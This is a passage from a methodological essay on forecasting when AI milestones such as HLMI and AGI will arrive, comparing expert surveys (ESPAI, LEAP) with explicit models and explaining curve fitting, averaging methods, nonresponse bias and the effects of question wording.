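# Expert Surveys and Explicit Models for Forecasting AI Milestones

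## Two ways to put a date on an AI milestone

Forecasters of AI milestones estimate when AI systems will first reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every task that people do, and how likely the systems are to reach it by a given year. They use two main methods. Some ask many specialists for probabilities and combine the answers. Others build a quantitative model, enter figures for inputs such as spending and computing power, and compute a date.

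Forecasts in circulation in late 2026 differ by decades. In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their answers, reported in Hungarian in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the same survey, a question about occupations instead of tasks produced a date of 2098. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use a mathematical model of AI progress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They forecast that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, an AI company will probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers working without AI.

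This spread comes partly from disagreement about the future and partly from people answering different questions. Telling the two apart requires a few terms.

### Credences, curves and medians

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Let T be the year in which a milestone arrives. A forecaster's cumulative curve gives, for each year t, their credence F(t) = P(T ≤ t) that the milestone will have arrived by the end of that year. The curve never falls, because a milestone that has been reached stays reached. It may level off below 1 if the forecaster thinks the milestone might never arrive.

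The median is the year in which the curve passes 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's statement of personal views, gives three points on such a curve for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 (the median) and 75% by 2045. The probability takes seven years to rise from 25% to 50% and eleven more to reach 75%. The remaining 25% covers every year after 2045 and the possibility that the blogger's views are entirely wrong.

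Headlines usually report only a forecast's median, which leaves out how the probability is spread across other dates. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tabulated older forecasts, including two from 2022 with nearly the same median. The median was 2039 for the users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, and 2040 for Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a well-known model of her own. But the Metaculus users gave a 29% chance of arrival by 2030, while Cotra gave 15%. Cotra's forecast reached 90% in 2077, and theirs reached it in 2193. Anyone planning for the next eight years, or for the next eighty, would have drawn quite different conclusions from the two forecasts.

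"Median" has a second use that causes confusion in surveys. A group's median answer is the middle one, with half the answers above it and half below. So a report may include the phrase "the median expert's median year," which uses the word in both senses.

### Asking people and computing an answer

An expert survey is a forecast made by asking many specialists for probabilities or dates and combining their answers. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each respondent's three points, without considering how the respondent arrived at them, and merge the curves into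 one.

An explicit model computes a forecast from stated inputs using a stated formula, so anyone can change an input and see how the forecast changes. As a simplified example, suppose that a milestone requires K times as much computing power as the best systems use today, and that the available computing power doubles every d years. The milestone is then d × log₂K years away. If K is 1,000, that is about ten doublings, or five years if computing power doubles every six months. A critic who thinks K is a million gets about twenty doublings and a wait of ten years. Another critic who accepts the 1,000 but expects each doubling to take a year also gets ten years.

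K and d are intermediate inputs, meaning quantities that a model uses to calculate its date. The model shows that the two critics disagree about these inputs even though they agree on the date. If both had simply answered "ten years" in a survey, the survey would not have shown their disagreement.

Real models have more inputs, and their builders are unsure of most of them. They usually give each input a probability distribution, draw a value for each at random, compute the date, and repeat this many thousands of times. The model's probability that the milestone arrives by 2040 is the share of draws in which it does, and calculating that share for every year gives a cumulative curve. Surveys also produce cumulative curves, so readers may be tempted to lay one over the other.

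Epoch AI divides forecasts into model-based ones, which come from an explicit model, and judgement-based ones, which a person or group makes without one. Judgement-based forecasts can come from expert surveys, Metaculus, teams of forecasters chosen for their record on earlier questions, or a blogger listing opinions.

A specialist forecasting by judgement can use everything they know, including hunches about research directions that nobody has managed to put into a formula. An explicit model contains only what its builder put into it, but a reader can examine each part.

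### The milestones

Forecasters have dated many different events, and four names recur.

The 2042 figure is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2098 figure is for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so neither requires employers to have replaced anyone.

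80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, points out that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. It is hard to see why occupations should take 56 years longer to automate than the tasks they consist of. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers do not know either, but they suspect that differences in definition and in the form of the questions contribute.

Many explicit models forecast transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can directly observe whether a change is that large, so modellers often substitute something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

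Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most popular name for an AI milestone, but its meaning is the least settled, so a date for AGI is of little use without a definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus sets four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours objects that this definition is both too strict and too lax, because one system could transform office work and science but fail the robotics condition, while another could meet all four conditions and still be unable to hold down most remote jobs.

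Defining a milestone doesn't always prevent confusion, because the same name can be given different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes HLMI in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task. In another, it gives an older definition, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The older milestone is far easier to reach, so forecasters could give different dates for the two without disagreeing.

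The RAND review usefully distinguishes three stages. A capability exists when some system, perhaps one still inside the company that built it, can do the task. Deployment comes when people use that capability widely. Transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment or security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may well spread faster, since a company can release software worldwide in a day, but some delay is likely. So, in the review's example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

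One person can hold both kinds of view. The *Astral Codex Ten* forecast puts even odds on AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and even odds on AI actually doing half of them less than ten years after that. Medians do not add exactly, but the second event would fall around the mid-2040s. If asked "when will AI take over office work?", the blogger could say 2034 or 2044, depending on whether the question was about what AI could do or what it was actually doing.

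Differences in definition and timing also explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2042. Lifland and Halstead's milestone covers research at an AI company, whereas HLMI covers every task, including plumbing. The survey is almost two years older than the forecast, and its respondents had not seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. But these differences don't explain the whole gap. The title of the 2027 forecast refers to an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid improvement in which AI systems build better AI systems. People who expect one in 2027 are unlikely to think AI will need another fifteen years to master the remaining tasks. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement across the field, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

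### Inside and outside views

Some of that remaining disagreement comes from how forecasters choose to reason. Forecasters who take an inside view look at the details of the case, including what has to be built, what it requires, and how fast each part is moving. Those who take an outside view set these details aside and use base rates, which are estimates of how often, or after how long, similar events have happened before.

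One model in Epoch AI's review is a clear example of an inside view. It forecasts the arrival of whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire human brain on a computer. The model splits the problem into four parts: computing hardware, a project with enough money to pay for it, brain scanning, and the neuroscience needed to make sense of the scan. Each part has a probability distribution over arrival dates. Emulation requires all four parts, so its date is the latest of the four.

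This approach lets one discuss the scanning estimate with experts on scanning. Its weakness is that a small assumption about how the parts fit together can change the forecast a lot. The author treats the four dates as independent. Suppose each part has a 50% chance of being ready by some year. If the dates are independent, the chance that all four parts are ready is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the dates are perfectly correlated, it is 50%. Epoch AI notes that better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience, so the true chance is somewhere in between, and assuming independence makes the forecast too late.

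A model in the same review, which builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, is an example of an outside view. Hanson looked at humanity's rare shifts to a new and much faster mode of economic production, and at how many times the economy doubled in size between shifts. The model turns those counts into a distribution over the number of doublings still to come before the next shift. Because the calculation doesn't involve computers, it is protected from enthusiasm about the latest product. But it predicts the next economic shift, whatever the cause. To get a date for AI, the forecaster must also estimate how likely AI is to cause that shift, which requires an inside view.

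In Epoch AI's collection, the inside-view models gave earlier dates than the outside-view models, whose medians all fell after 2100. They differ mainly because outside views assign a lot of probability to the distant future, in case AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet thought of. Defenders of the outside view consider this its main strength, since a list of known obstacles always omits the unknown ones. Critics reply that the method depends on finding similar earlier events, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that history offers close analogies to AGI. The criticism is fair, but a forecaster who rejects every base rate must still choose a starting probability.

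Forecasts based on models and forecasts based on judgement can both use either an inside or an outside view. Of the five models that Epoch AI reviewed, two used an inside view and three an outside view. A survey respondent can also use either, and readers can't tell which from the number the respondent gives.

### Where judgement and models mix

Surveys can also draw on models, since, as Epoch AI acknowledges, people who give judgement-based forecasts may use model output as one of their inputs. The *Astral Codex Ten* forecast, for example, has no formula, but it relies on a graph of time horizons. It also credits the AI Futures Project, which publishes the work of Lifland and Halstead, with some of the best modelling of how AI might speed up its own development. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes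 a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR measures time horizons, and modellers extrapolate them.

Surveys now ask directly about quantities that a modeller would use as intermediate inputs. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster (a forecaster selected for an accurate record on earlier questions) and 2037 for the median member of the public.

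Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that agreement among independent methods strengthens the signal. That is true to the extent that the methods are independent, but if survey respondents have read the models, an error in a model can reappear in the survey and look like confirmation.

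Models also rely on judgement, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One milestone in their model is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would keep it over its human programmers if forced to choose. The original version of the model extended the trend in time horizons until it reached the level that an Automated Coder would need. The modellers say that this level is unclear, and that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is bending upwards, and that a modeller's choice on this point alone can lead to vastly different predictions.

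They now prefer a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after another. This may well be an improvement, but somebody must still decide what uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

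Combining several models takes more judgement. Epoch AI asked its staff how much weight they would give each of the five models. One gave 83% to Cotra's model, which takes an inside view based on the computing power of brains, and 8% to a model based on base rates. A colleague gave the same two models 42% and 50%.

Even the 2027 date that began this comparison depends partly on judgment. Lifland and colleagues present it as their all-things-considered forecast, which weighs the model together with everything else they know. They revised it after METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They published in haste and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

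A model-based forecast is better understood as a judgement broken into parts and written down. Whether this improves the forecast is an empirical question. If asking about occupations instead of tasks can move a survey's forecast by 56 years, what does the survey measure? If a model's builders must guess the most important inputs, what does the model add? And where the outcome is already known, which method was more accurate?

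## Surveys of AI researchers and how one headline date is computed

AI Impacts reports that researchers give HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. It calculates that year by combining respondents' answers into a single curve, so no respondent need have given 2042. The result depends on who took part and on how their answers are combined. Outsiders can check both for the 2023 round because AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data.

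### Four rounds of one survey

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, trace surveys of AI experts on such questions back to 2009. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their questionnaire, published in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), used the older, easier definition of HLMI, which covered only most professions. In 2016, AI Impacts kept the name and the three probabilities but applied them to its own, much harder milestone.

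AI Impacts sends its survey, ESPAI, to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Until 2022 it used two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has used six venues. The questions have hardly changed. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Their description contradicts the instruction, although it would explain why the date for FAOL is so late.

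For each round, the table shows the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and the figures for the fourth come from Portfolio.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
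| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round, because the first announcement, *2022 AI expert survey results*, put HLMI 37 years away. The announcement acknowledged that leaving out the FAOL answers biased the figure.

The shift in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) understates how much closer it is forecast to be, because time also passes between survey rounds. HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Most of that change came after the 2022 round, which still put HLMI about 37 years away. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later, which is hard to explain if both reflect one underlying expectation. In the fourteen months between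 the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier.

The 2023 shift probably didn't result from inviting people from four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 questions about narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the forecast dates for these moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of them the date moved later.

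Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolated that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI in 2023 and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The projection ignores any acceleration, and reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, but the result gives some support to the earlier date.

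The December 2024 round deserves the most weight because it is the latest. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. It did not publish the results until September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still had to treat the 2047 figure as the most recent from a large survey.

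A much smaller survey suggests how far opinion may have moved since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports, in Romanian, that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026. It found that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far less than HLMI requires. With only 103 respondents, sampling error alone could put each percentage off by about eight points. The survey cannot replace the 2042 figure, but it is a reason to doubt that researchers would still give that date today.

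### The people who did not answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not respond. How much this matters depends on whether they would have answered differently. Let r be the response rate, m₁ the average credence among those who answered, and m₂ the average that the others would have given. The average for everyone invited is r·m₁ + (1 − r)·m₂, so the survey's figure is wrong by

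(1 − r)(m₁ − m₂).

At a response rate of 10%, the error in a survey's average is nine tenths of the difference between respondents and nonrespondents, m₁ − m₂. Suppose respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on average, and nonrespondents would have said 40%. The true average would be 41%, so the survey would be off by 9 percentage points. At a response rate of 26%, the true average would be about 43%, and the survey would still be off by about 7 points. Arguments about nonresponse bias therefore have to focus mostly on the size of m₁ − m₂.

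A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that many AI researchers are not much concerned about AI's risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). ESPAI's response rates are ordinary compared with those of other surveys. An earlier analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it also implied a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

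Her more important points concern who chose to respond. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress," so people who dismiss AI risk have no obvious reason to decline. In 2023, AI Impacts offered one small group $50 each and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the payment to everyone. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

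Grace and her colleagues also looked up the characteristics of people who had not responded. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of those invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date slightly earlier.

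This is a good reply to the charge that people worried about AI filled the sample, but a weaker defence of the dates. In the FAQ's most persuasive check, respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, 5%, as everyone else. Grace does not report the same check for HLMI. A comparison of sex or place of study also cannot detect a difference of opinion between two people who match on both. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is centuries away might well delete an invitation about the future of AI progress because the subject seems pointless. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but we can infer little from this about how many sceptics declined.

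In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take the survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to avoid consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of nearly eighteen thousand are too few to draw conclusions from. A better test, which Grace suggests, would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents answer differently. She counts non-response bias among the survey's remaining weaknesses but doubts that it changes the results much.

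Some researchers were never invited to take the survey. AI Impacts draws its names from venues where the leading AI companies publish less and less, so their researchers are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio. This probably makes the date later, because the heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does. It also means that coverage is lowest among the people who have seen the newest systems.

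### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent answers a timing question in one of two forms. Half receive fixed-probabilities questions, which ask for the number of years until the milestone reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The other half receive fixed-years questions, which ask for the probability that the milestone arrives within each of three periods. The periods are 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL and 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The 40-year period began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts has kept it for consistency. The two forms produce systematically different dates because they are worded differently. Both give the analysts three points for each respondent.

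The analysts clean the answers before using them. In 2023 they threw out 555 of about 17,800 answers in which the probabilities fell over time, because cumulative probabilities cannot fall. If someone wrote "2033" instead of a number of years, the analysts changed it to 10. They replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years.

Each respondent gives only three points. Suppose one expects the probability to reach 50% in 20 years, while another gives a 30% chance within 10 years. To average their probabilities for 15 years from now, the analysts need a value from each of them for that year, which neither gave. So the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and read the missing values from it.

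AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 1. If t is the number of years from the survey, the curve is

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)·θᵏ) · ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The shape k determines how the curve bends, and the scale θ stretches or compresses it along the time axis. These are the only two numbers that the analyst can adjust.

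A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so making it pass through two points determines the rest of the curve. In 2023, the median answers on HLMI among respondents to the fixed-probabilities questions were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k of about 1.5 passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after a little over 50 years, which happens to be close to the third answer. But someone might give the same first two answers and put the 90% mark 200 years away, perhaps because they suspect that the last few tasks will be extremely hard. No gamma curve can match all three of this person's answers, because the only one that fits the first two still reaches 90% after about 50 years.

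When no curve matches all three points exactly, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the curve's. Adamczewski shows that, as a result, the fitted curve often passes almost exactly through two of the points and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. In one of his examples, the respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The difference is less than 0.1, so its square is less than 0.01. But the curve lowers the chance of waiting more than 150 years from the respondent's 10% to 0.02%, a factor of 500.

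Adamczewski proposes measuring errors with log loss instead, which penalises such mistakes near 0 and 1 much more heavily. He also tries a more flexible family of curves that pass through all three points exactly, which he developed and keeps proprietary. He estimates that more than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor.

The headline date, which he computes by averaging everyone's curves, barely changes with the family of curves or the measure of error he uses. This is partly because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he says he does not fully understand why the poor ones have so little effect. They are still a reason not to trust a fitted curve as a record of any one person's beliefs.

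### From many curves to one date

The next step is to combine the curves, and here the choice of method does matter. AI Impacts takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. For n respondents with curves F₁ to Fₙ, the combined curve in year t is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. In 2023 the HLMI average used answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL average used answers from 774, since each respondent received only some of the questions.

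Averaging probabilities limits how far a few people can move the result, because someone who says "never" can contribute nothing lower than 0%. If analysts instead averaged the years in which respondents reach 50%, a few very late answers could raise the average without limit. In the 2023 data, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, while the median was 70. If eight people in a thousand say "never" and the analysts count each as 100 million years, those answers alone are enough to produce an average of 800,000.

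Another option is to take the median of the respondents' credences for each year. Taking the median year for each probability gives the same curve.

An example with five imaginary respondents shows how the mean and the median differ. Suppose their credences that a milestone will be reached by some early year are 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The median is 5%, but the two confident respondents pull the mean up to about 32%. For a much later year, the same five might say 10%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The median is then 95%, while one doubter holds the mean down to about 77%. So the median starts lower than the mean, rises more steeply, and overtakes it. Adamczewski finds this pattern for every milestone he plots.

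The split among respondents is strongest for full automation of labor (FAOL). For 2040 and 2060, a large majority give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. An average of 50% for such a year combines these two clusters, and hardly any respondents think the probability is near 50%.

Statisticians have proposed other ways of combining probabilities. One well-known method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. This involves converting each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability.

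Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasters to show the difference. In the first pair, one forecaster says 1% and the other says 10%. In the second pair, one says 0.1% and the other says 10%. The arithmetic means are

(1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.5% and (0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%.

One forecaster has become ten times more doubtful, and the average has hardly moved. Now take the odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1/99, a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9, and a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1/999. The geometric means are

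√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0335 and √(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0105,

which are probabilities of about 3.2% and 1.0%. This method takes the change from 1% to 0.1% seriously.

How much an extreme answer should affect the average depends on the evidence behind it. The arithmetic mean discards most of the information in an answer of 0.1%, which is sensible if the forecaster is merely overconfident but loses useful information if the forecaster has strong evidence. For ESPAI, the choice of average is partly limited in practice because many respondents answer 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero if nobody answers 100%, and the mean is undefined if some respondents answer 0% and others answer 100%.

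One can still use the geometric mean of odds by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, such as treating anything below 1% as 1%, but the choice of cut-off then largely determines the result. Adamczewski uses this idea to describe the arithmetic mean, which on the ESPAI data gives roughly the same curve as a geometric mean of odds that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. That is a strange way to handle a survey that asks half of its respondents for the years in which their probability reaches exactly 10% and 90%.

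### A different date from the same answers

Adamczewski then recalculates the 2023 result with his preferred method. He uses his flexible curves, takes the median instead of the mean, and pools the answers on HLMI and FAOL with equal weight.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
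| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation of FAOL by the original method gives 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The even-chance year in the pooled result is 26 years later than the one most people quote. Nearly all of that difference comes from including the FAOL answers, since his method and the original one give very similar even-chance years when applied to HLMI alone. Using the median instead of the mean affects the later dates. Under the original method, the gap between the 20% and 80% points is 79 years for HLMI and almost eight centuries for FAOL, because the mean cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of the respondents have curves that stay near zero. The median is not affected by how far away those respondents' dates are, and the gap in the pooled result shrinks to 55 years.

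Adamczewski is cautious about whether 2073 is a better answer than 2047. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it only because it gives the same result in both directions. He is moderately confident about pooling, because he thinks the two questions ask about nearly the same thing. He also argues that anyone who objects to mixing answers to different questions should object to the original method, which already mixes the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

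He also argues for pooling on practical grounds, because readers will remember only one number even if the researchers report two. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven of them reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but the preference for HLMI is not surprising, since its date is closer and makes a better story.

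The practical argument is convincing as a criticism of how people use the survey, but 2073 is harder to defend as a forecast. If respondents understood the two milestones as different events, the pooled date is a forecast of neither. If they understood them as the same event, their different answers show that at least one question produced a badly flawed answer, and averaging it with the other does not correct it. It seems better to report both dates and say that nobody knows why they differ. The December 2024 results do this, giving 2042 and 2098 side by side.

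Adamczewski's best suggestion is that short summaries replace the year given a 50% chance with two points on the curve, for example that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Readers would then at least know that the forecast covers half a century.

### What the confidence band leaves out

The published charts show the combined curve with a narrow shaded band labelled as a 95% confidence interval. Far fewer than 95% of the experts' forecasts fall inside the band, though a casual reader could easily take the label to mean that 95% do.

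The analysts draw the band by bootstrapping. They pick respondents at random from the real sample, allowing the same person to be picked more than once, until they have a new sample of the same size. They average the curves in the new sample, then repeat the process many times. The band contains the middle 95% of these averages. It shows how much the average might have differed with a different random sample of similar respondents.

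A large sample can give a very precise average even if the respondents disagree sharply. Suppose 1,700 people answer a question, and half say 0% and half say 100%. The average is 50%, and the confidence interval runs from about 48% to 52%, a range that contains nobody's answer.

The band also narrows with the square root of the number of respondents, so a survey four times as large has a band half as wide. The 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, and its band is visibly thinner. Grace and colleagues warn in their caption that this reflects the larger sample and that respondents' views had not converged. The band leaves out any error from people who did not respond, since it is computed by resampling only those who did.

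To show how much respondents actually disagree, Adamczewski shades the region that contains the middle half of their individual curves. In his pooled version, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the estimates runs from 25% to 100%. He also tried shading the middle 95%, which covered almost the whole chart.

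Some of that spread comes from pooling people who answered different questions. But people asked the same question in the same form also gave widely different answers. In 2023, one group of respondents estimated the probability of HLMI within 20 years. The median answer was 30%, but about one in seven said 4% or less, and about as many said 75% or more.

At most some of these people can be close to the truth. Grace accepts this, but points out that a group's average can still be good when its members are poor forecasters, provided their errors cancel out. If most researchers share an error, because they read the same papers or are all reacting to the same product launch, the average will contain that error and the confidence band will be just as narrow.

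### A panel that answers more than once

AI Impacts recruits new respondents for every round, so part of any change between rounds may come from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It also includes around 1,400 especially engaged members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the first results.

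In its eighth survey wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists rated AI on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. On average, the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their ratings modestly, the experts from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

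The eighth wave also included a question about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

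The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI in this sense would arrive before 2100. When asked to assume that it would, experts gave a median arrival year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. It is the even-chance year only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the true even-chance year is somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since the medians of separate answers do not have to belong to the same person.)

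The LEAP experts gave a later date for AGI than ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI, even though AGI should come first and the LEAP experts had seen 16 more months of progress. LEAP's AGI does not have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and may cost more than a human, whereas HLMI has to do every task more cheaply than a human. The two surveys polled different groups, and the institute reports median answers while AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves.

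The LEAP question asks when more than half of the panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. Unlike most questions about AGI, this one will eventually have a clear answer. But a panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045.

The institute has misdescribed answers to this type of question before. In the first wave, it asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert predicted 23%. Its report presented this as the probability of that scenario. A commenter on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), objected that the survey hadn't asked for a probability, and the institute corrected its wording. The AGI results have a similar but smaller ambiguity. A footnote describes AGI as a system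 that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

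## Experiments on the wording of survey questions

AI Impacts words many of its questions in more than one way and gives each version to a random group of respondents. Random assignment should make the groups similar in their views, so if their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording caused the difference.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). It asked half of each group to answer in years and the other half to answer in probabilities. The table gives the median answers, which Adamczewski tabulated from the published data.

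| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Four groups of similar people answered what is arguably the same question. The typical member of one group said the probability would reach 10% in five years, while the typical member of another said fifty.

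### Tasks or occupations

The HLMI question is directly about when machines can do every task. FAOL respondents first read a definition of a fully automatable occupation. They then read that full automation of labor arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The sentence stating this refers to an occupation as "the task."

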